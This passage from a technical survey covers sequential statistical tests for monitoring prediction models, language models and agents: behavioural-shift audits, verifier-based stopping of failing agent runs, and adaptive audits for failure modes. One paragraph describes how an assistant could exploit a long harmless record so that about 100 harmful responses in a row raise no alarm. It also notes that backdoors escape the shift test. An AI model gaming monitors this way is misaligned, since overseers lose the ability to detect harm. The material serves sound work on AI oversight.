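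The most reliable remedy is to assign follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities that may favour the recommended treatment. The monitor then weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient received. The same correction works in a betting test. To check that at least a share $c$ of the warnings would be correct without follow-up, the gambler multiplies her capital after each warning by

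$$1+\lambda(c-W),$$

where $W$ is $1/q$ if the patient received no follow-up and was readmitted, and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the probability of receiving no follow-up. If the model meets the standard, the expected factor is at most 1, so the false-alarm bound holds. To keep her capital from becoming negative, λ can be at most $1/(1/q-c)$. For $c=0.6$, this limit is 2.5 if nobody receives follow-up, but only about 0.11 if nine in ten flagged patients do. Validity is restored, but detection can be very slow.

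If randomisation is impossible, the hospital can estimate the treatment probabilities from records collected before monitoring starts. This is valid only if every kind of patient has some chance of either treatment and the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the outcome. The more accurate the model is, the less likely the first condition is to hold, because clinicians will follow its advice more consistently. The hospital cannot confirm the second condition from its data.

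Feng and colleagues also consider a different null hypothesis that avoids the weights, under which the model's risk predictions are not too extreme for any subgroup, given the treatment each patient received. With observational data, testing this null still requires complete records, but it does not require that every patient could have received either treatment.

They compared these options in 12 simulated settings with CUSUM-type charts, whose limits allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The model deteriorated after patient 500, either for everyone or only for a subgroup. The unadjusted monitor was fastest when the whole population changed, because its bias already pushed it towards an alarm, but in other settings it was among the slowest. Of the adjusted methods, the test for over-confident predictions was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation sped up detection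 when the failure affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the failure affected those without, because randomisation reduced the number of patients in that group. Because the over-confidence test is more sensitive, an alarm may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that it was poorly calibrated for some small group from the beginning.

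## 2024–2026: monitoring language models and agents

The prediction models in the previous section produced one checkable outcome per case. A language model writes free text, which someone has to score before a test can use it. An agent, a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps, may take hundreds of actions before anyone can judge the result. Recent work on these systems deals with three tasks, each with its own null hypothesis.

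| Task | Null hypothesis | Alternative | One observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that a model has changed | Its behaviour differs from the approved version's by at most a set tolerance | It differs by more | One prompt, answered by both versions |
| Stop a run that is going wrong | This run will end in a correct or safe result | It will not | One run, scored after every step |
| Find unknown failures | Every sufficiently large group of inputs meets a standard | At least one group falls short | One test case from a group the auditor picks |

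A guarantee for one task does not apply to the others. For example, if a monitor wrongly stops at most 5% of successful runs, the operator still cannot use it to determine whether the model has changed since last month. Late, missing and proxy labels also cause problems for all three tasks.

### Has the model changed?

A developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose may change its behaviour elsewhere without noticing. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test for such changes. It needs no access to the model's internals. Each prompt goes to both the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If the scores are $b$ and $b'$, the gambler's capital changes by the factor

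$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier prompts to make her capital grow as fast as possible. Its values always lie strictly between −½ and ½, so the factor cannot become negative. The tolerance ε defines the null hypothesis, under which no network of the permitted kind can separate the two models by more than ε on average:

$$\sup_{\phi}\,E[\phi(b)-\phi(b')]\le\varepsilon.$$

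The left side is the neural net distance between the models. Under the null, the factor's expected value is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ is valid no matter how badly the network learns.

With ε = 0, any change in the distribution of scores counts as a failure. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. They compared each version's toxicity with the original's at α = 5%. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

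Most developers will want to allow some change. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring the distance produced by a change they consider harmless. For toxicity, they changed Llama 3's sampling settings, which produced a distance of 0.0038. They then trained Llama 3 on five unrelated groups of tasks, such as translation or turning code into text. All five versions became more toxic, and at small tolerances the test flagged all of them in every run. The most toxic version, trained on code description, stereotype detection and sentence changes, was further from the original than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

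The test raised an alarm less often as the tolerance approached a version's measured distance. For one version, three of 24 runs raised an alarm even though the tolerance was larger than that distance. This could be chance, since a test with a true error rate of 5% produces three or more false alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The true distance may also have been larger than the tolerance, since the measured distance is only an estimate.

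In the translation experiment, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya's translations were much better, with an average BLEU score of 0.297 against 0.168 for Llama 3. An alarm therefore shows only that behaviour has changed, and someone must still check whether it has become worse.

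In the assistant example, suppose that 1% of the baseline's responses and 3% of the current model's are harmful, independently of each other. With a tolerance of ε = 0, the gambler wins when only the current model's response is harmful and loses when only the baseline's is. At the best stake, her log capital grows by 0.0053 per prompt on average, so she needs about 560 prompts for her capital to reach 20. She would need 228 if she knew the baseline's rate.

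Now suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, which corresponds to ε of about 0.01 if φ can use nearly its full range. Dividing by $e^{\varepsilon}$ reduces the gambler's log capital by 0.01 per prompt, more than she can gain by betting. The test will usually miss this failure, although the change is twice the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test has power one only if the gain from the network's bets exceeds this reduction, which no network can achieve here. The reduction is smaller if the gambler stakes only a fraction $c$ of the maximum, because dividing by $1+c\varepsilon$ is then enough. With $c$ = 0.27, her capital grows again and she needs about 2,200 prompts.

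The result also depends on which prompts the auditor sends. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to catch backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on rare trigger inputs. The test also needs a scoring function for the behaviour being tested, and nobody has a reliable one for deception yet.

### Stopping a run that is going wrong

An agent that solves a problem in many steps can go wrong early and waste the remaining steps. Developers therefore use verifiers, models that score the work after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) turns these scores into a sequential test of the null hypothesis that the run will end in a correct answer.

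Let $S_1,\dots,S_t$ be the scores so far, $p_{\text{ok}}$ their joint density in successful runs and $p_{\text{fail}}$ their joint density in failed ones. The test statistic is the density ratio

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{ok}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

This is a likelihood ratio, so it is a test martingale in successful runs. This holds even though scores within a run depend heavily on one another, because the densities describe the whole sequence. If both densities were known, the monitor could stop a run as soon as the ratio reached $1/\alpha$, and it would stop at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs.

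In practice nobody knows the densities, and estimating the joint density of a long sequence is difficult. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut:

$$M_t=\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}\times\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

The operator collects runs with known outcomes and trains a classifier for each step to predict failure from the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression. A ratio of 20 corresponds to a 94% predicted chance of failure if the agent succeeds 57% of the time, and to 69% if it succeeds 90% of the time.

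Because of this dependence on the success rate, a well-calibrated score does not limit false alarms by itself. In an extreme example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the remaining 1%, and both figures are accurate. A monitor that stops every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

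#### When the densities are estimated

An estimated ratio is no longer an exact martingale, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. For example, when $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20. If the estimate is always twice the true ratio, the test raises an alarm when the true ratio is only 10, and the false-alarm bound doubles to 10%. In the experiments, a version of the test that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of six datasets.

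E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from data. The operator sets aside a second group of successful runs that the classifiers have not seen and records the highest estimated ratio in each. The threshold is one of these maxima, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of future successful runs will exceed it. The overall false-alarm probability is then at most α + δ. For a total of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful runs in the second group, because with fewer the procedure never stops a run.

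The guarantee now depends on future runs resembling the calibration runs, so a new model version or a different mix of tasks can invalidate it. The quality of the estimate affects only how many failures the monitor catches. The guarantee also applies to each run separately, so an operator with 1,000 successful runs a day must expect up to 50 false stops a day, whereas the lifetime bounds in earlier sections cover all the responses together.

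Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents. On one set of question-answering tasks, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, it stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Stopping runs whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. A calibrated threshold on the raw score stopped only 12% of successful runs, but only 36% of failing ones. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). The simpler methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

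#### A single calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from July 2026, asked whether the density ratio is worth the trouble. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as the verifier's score falls below one fixed threshold. In the simpler of two versions, the operator takes the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{safe calibration runs flagged}+1}{\text{safe calibration runs}+1}$$

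does not exceed the false-alarm limit. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. This controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound and controls the rate for all but a small share of calibration sets.

In the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B worked through mathematics problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A third model compared the final answers with the correct solutions, and a fourth scored each step. All monitors received the same scores and calibration data, and Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison ten times at false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%. They included two versions of E-valuator, the anytime version with the threshold $1/\alpha$ and one with a threshold set from data.

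The anytime version exceeded its limit on Mistral's answers at the 5% and 10% settings, and every other monitor stayed within its limits. The anytime version also caught the most failures at strict limits, but it had exceeded some of those limits. Among the other monitors, the strict single threshold and E-valuator with the data-based threshold caught about the same number of failures. The single thresholds raised alarms earlier, after about half of the run.

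Schirmer and colleagues average the delay before an alarm only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late in the run will look slower, even if it is just as fast on the easy ones. They report that the E-valuator monitors caught more wrong answers, but much later.

Results for harmful text were also mixed. In conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, E-valuator with the data-based threshold caught the most failures, but no monitor caught more than 80% with that dataset's general-purpose verifier. On a second dataset, whose verifier was trained for this task, the single thresholds did best and caught nearly all failures.

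A calibrated threshold on the raw score did poorly in the first paper and well in the second. The two thresholds follow almost the same rule, so the difference probably comes from the verifiers. The history of scores is useful when each score is a weak signal, but adds little when the latest score already summarises the run. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the probabilities that the language model gave to its own words, which needed no extra computation. At a limit of 30%, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to around 50%. That loss is larger than most of the differences between the monitors, so an operator would gain more from a better verifier than from a better test.

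An operator may prefer to limit missed failures instead. Schirmer and colleagues do this by calibrating their threshold on unsafe runs, which causes many false alarms when the limit is strict. They write that E-valuator cannot guarantee such a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can swap the two hypotheses, but the monitor would then have to wait until the end of each run and flag every run without enough evidence of success.

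#### Betting on simple rules

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, replace the verifier with rules a person can read, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool failed". A search procedure combines conditions like these into rules that apply rarely in successful runs and persistently in failing ones. The gambler then bets that the rules apply more often than a reference rate.

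In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model tried to fix 300 software bugs, with 180 used for learning and 120 for evaluation. The reference rate was 78%. Each step at which the rules applied multiplied the gambler's capital by 1.065, and every other step multiplied it by 0.77. With a threshold of 100, the monitor could not stop any run before the 73rd step. It stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 35%.

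### Searching for unknown failures

An auditor who tests a new system looks where she expects trouble, follows up on errors and stops when she has seen enough, so her cases are not a random sample. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* what such an audit can prove. They set up two null hypotheses, one for the system and one for the auditor.

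The model's null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode, meaning that its average score is at least $q$ in every group of inputs that makes up at least, say, 5% of use. The auditor's null is that her search will succeed, meaning that from test case $m$ at the latest, she will pick only failing groups, where $m$ is her exploration budget. At most one of these nulls can be true, so she can test both at level α without correcting for multiple tests. Both are false if a failure mode exists and she does not find it.

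To test the model's null, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and bets that the model's answers in that group are wrong more often than $q$ allows. Under the null, every group she could pick meets the standard, so no bet has a positive expected gain, however she chooses the groups. She must draw the case at random rather than pick the question that looks hardest, because a single question makes up far less than 5% of use and the null does not limit the error rate on groups that small.

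Failures of this kind are often large, so they can show up quickly. Suppose the standard is 85% correct answers. A gambler who knows the group and its rate of correct answers needs on average about 6 cases to reach a capital of 20 if that rate is 40%, about 25 if it is 65%, and about 135 if it is 77%.

#### Why passing takes longer

Testing the auditor's null is harder. Zhou and colleagues prove that, even when this null is false, no anytime-valid test can reject it with probability above α before the budget $m$ is spent.

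The proof compares two possible audits. In the first, the auditor's search fails, so a good test should reject her null. Suppose a test does so before case $m$ with probability above α. The second audit has the same groups before case $m$, but from then on the auditor picks only failing groups, so her null is true. The data before case $m$ have the same distribution in both audits, so the test also rejects with probability above α in the second, where it must not. The test makes this error because good results, however many, don't rule out a failure in the next group.

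The auditor therefore starts this test only at case $m$, and bets from then on that the answers meet the standard. With a standard of 85%, a correct answer multiplies her capital by at most 1/0.85, about 1.18, so she needs at least 19 correct answers to reach 20. With a budget of 40, the system cannot pass before the 58th case.

By itself, a pass means only that this auditor's search did not settle on failing groups. Zhou and colleagues show that the two nulls become exact opposites as $m$ grows if the auditor's strategy is certain to settle on a failing group in the long run whenever one exists. In that case, a pass shows that the system has no failure mode. Some learning algorithms meet this condition in theory, but the theorem does not establish how large $m$ must be for a finite budget.

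#### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues simulated a system answering 448 difficult science questions. In three of the four versions it was weak in chemistry, with accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% depending on the level of the questions. They simulated 100 audits for each setting, with an accuracy standard of 85% and a maximum of 250 cases per audit. The adaptive auditor did not know the questions' subjects and used a small neural network, retrained after every answer, to predict which questions the system would get wrong.

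This auditor found the weakness much more often than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan. She did best when she adjusted her bets to the observed failure rate and divided her capital among gamblers who started at different times. Dividing the capital keeps her from losing all of it early, while she is still learning where to look. An auditor who knew the failing group from the start needed only about 15 to 25 cases. An audit that short can only end in a failing verdict, since a pass takes at least 58 cases.

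The fixed sampling plans often ended with a pass even though the simulated system was weak in chemistry. These passes were correct as statements about the audits, but the audits were poor. When the system had no weakness, every method usually ended with a pass, but the adaptive auditor needed considerably more cases because she was better at finding the weakest groups.

In a second experiment, the system extracted social information, such as housing problems or drug use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in the 28 individual categories. With a standard of 83%, the same adaptive method was again the most powerful, except for an auditor who knew which categories were weak. The method learned to concentrate on those categories using only the text of the queries.

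### When the system adapts

In all three tasks, the next observation may depend on the earlier ones. An agent remembers its mistakes, a user who receives a refusal rephrases the request, and a developer updates the model after complaints. As with the first likelihood-ratio test, the false-alarm bound still holds if the null limits the chance of harm to 1% at every step, given everything that came before.

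Chen and colleagues prove that if the gambler never changes her bet, only the running average of these conditional rates has to stay within the limit. The log of the fair price of a fixed bet is a concave function of the failure rate, so uneven rates never raise the total price above that of a constant rate with the same average. In our test of 3% against 1%, the false-alarm bound still holds if an assistant fails at a rate of 0.5% for its first 1,000 responses and 1.5% for the next 1,000. If the average exceeds the limit in a small share of sound runs, the bound becomes α plus that share. The result doesn't cover a gambler who adjusts her stakes, because she could learn to bet only during the bad periods.

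The average detection time of 228 responses at a rate of 3% assumes that responses are independent and the rate is constant. If the assistant's conditional rate is at least 3% at every step, then by the argument with shared random numbers, the alarm comes no later on average than it would with independent responses at 3%. Chen and colleagues obtain a similar bound for a failing agent if the average conditional rate at which their rules apply stays high enough. Without such a lower limit on the rate, no bound on the detection time follows.

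An assistant whose behaviour depends on its record can exploit this. After 5,400 harmless responses, the gambler's capital has shrunk so far that about 100 harmful responses in a row will not trigger the alarm. As long as there is no alarm, the number of harmful responses among the first $n$ is below $2.68+0.0182n$, a limit that requires no assumption about probabilities. An operator who cannot accept a burst of 100 needs a monitor in which a long harmless record does not delay the alarm. CUSUM with a threshold of 4.2 raises an alarm by the fourth harmful response in a row, but it also raises occasional false alarms.

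Calibrated thresholds are more fragile than bets against a stated limit. E-valuator and the single threshold assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Learn then Bet* relaxes independence to exchangeability within the successful runs and within the failing ones, but exchangeability still rules out systematic change. If users learn which requests trigger the monitor, or an update changes how the agent writes, the calibration runs no longer show how often new runs will cross the threshold.

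### Whole interactions as the unit

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors should analyze whole interactions instead of isolated pairs of prompt and response. Each stage of an interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from users or tools, and depends on the stages before it. Users often care about the result of the whole sequence, such as a diagnosis or a series of actions. Xie recommends building monitors on the observable record of these stages and making the use of a model's internal states optional, since operators often cannot access them. The paper is a position piece without experiments, but a small calculation supports its main point.

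Suppose that the assistant holds conversations of ten responses each. In 98% of them every response is harmless, and in the other 2% each response is harmful with probability one half. The overall rate of harmful responses is 1%, as promised. But after one harmful response, the next one in the same conversation has a 50% chance of being harmful, far above the conditional limit. The test of 3% against 1%, applied to single responses, then raises a false alarm with probability above 20% instead of at most 5%.

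If the conversations are independent, the operator can avoid this by marking each one as a whole. The null might then be that at most 2% of conversations contain harm, and the alternative that at least 6% do. A one-sided test needs about 112 conversations on average, or 1,120 responses, to detect a rate of 6%. The original example needed only 228 responses, but it assumed that responses were independent, which they are not within these conversations. The monitor also can't count a conversation as harmless until it ends, so it cannot replace a monitor that stops a bad run midway.

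Even conversations may depend on one another, because a user returns or an agent has long-term memory. The limit must then apply to each conversation given all the earlier ones. For change detection, Xie suggests looking for a shift in the distribution of a score given the past, rather than in its overall distribution. After an alarm, the operator may have to replace old calibrations, because they describe the system as it was before the change.

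For some agents, nobody ever learns which actions were right. A coding agent that changes a website to attract more users never observes the true effect of a change, only noisy experiments. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of the whole sequence of decisions from e-values. In a simple version, let $e$ be the evidence that a particular change was wrong, with an expected value of at most 1 if it was right. Count the change as

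$$\max\left\{1-\frac{e-1}{4},\;0\right\}.$$

A right change then counts for at least 1 on average and a wrong one for at least 0, so the expected total is at least the expected number of right changes. An e-value of 5 or more removes a change from the count entirely. Expected values add up even when decisions depend on one another, so the agent may choose each change in response to earlier results. The general method also lets the operator stop the agent at any time and decide afterwards which decisions to include. Cho and colleagues used it to compare two Claude models that tried to speed up an open-source Python package.
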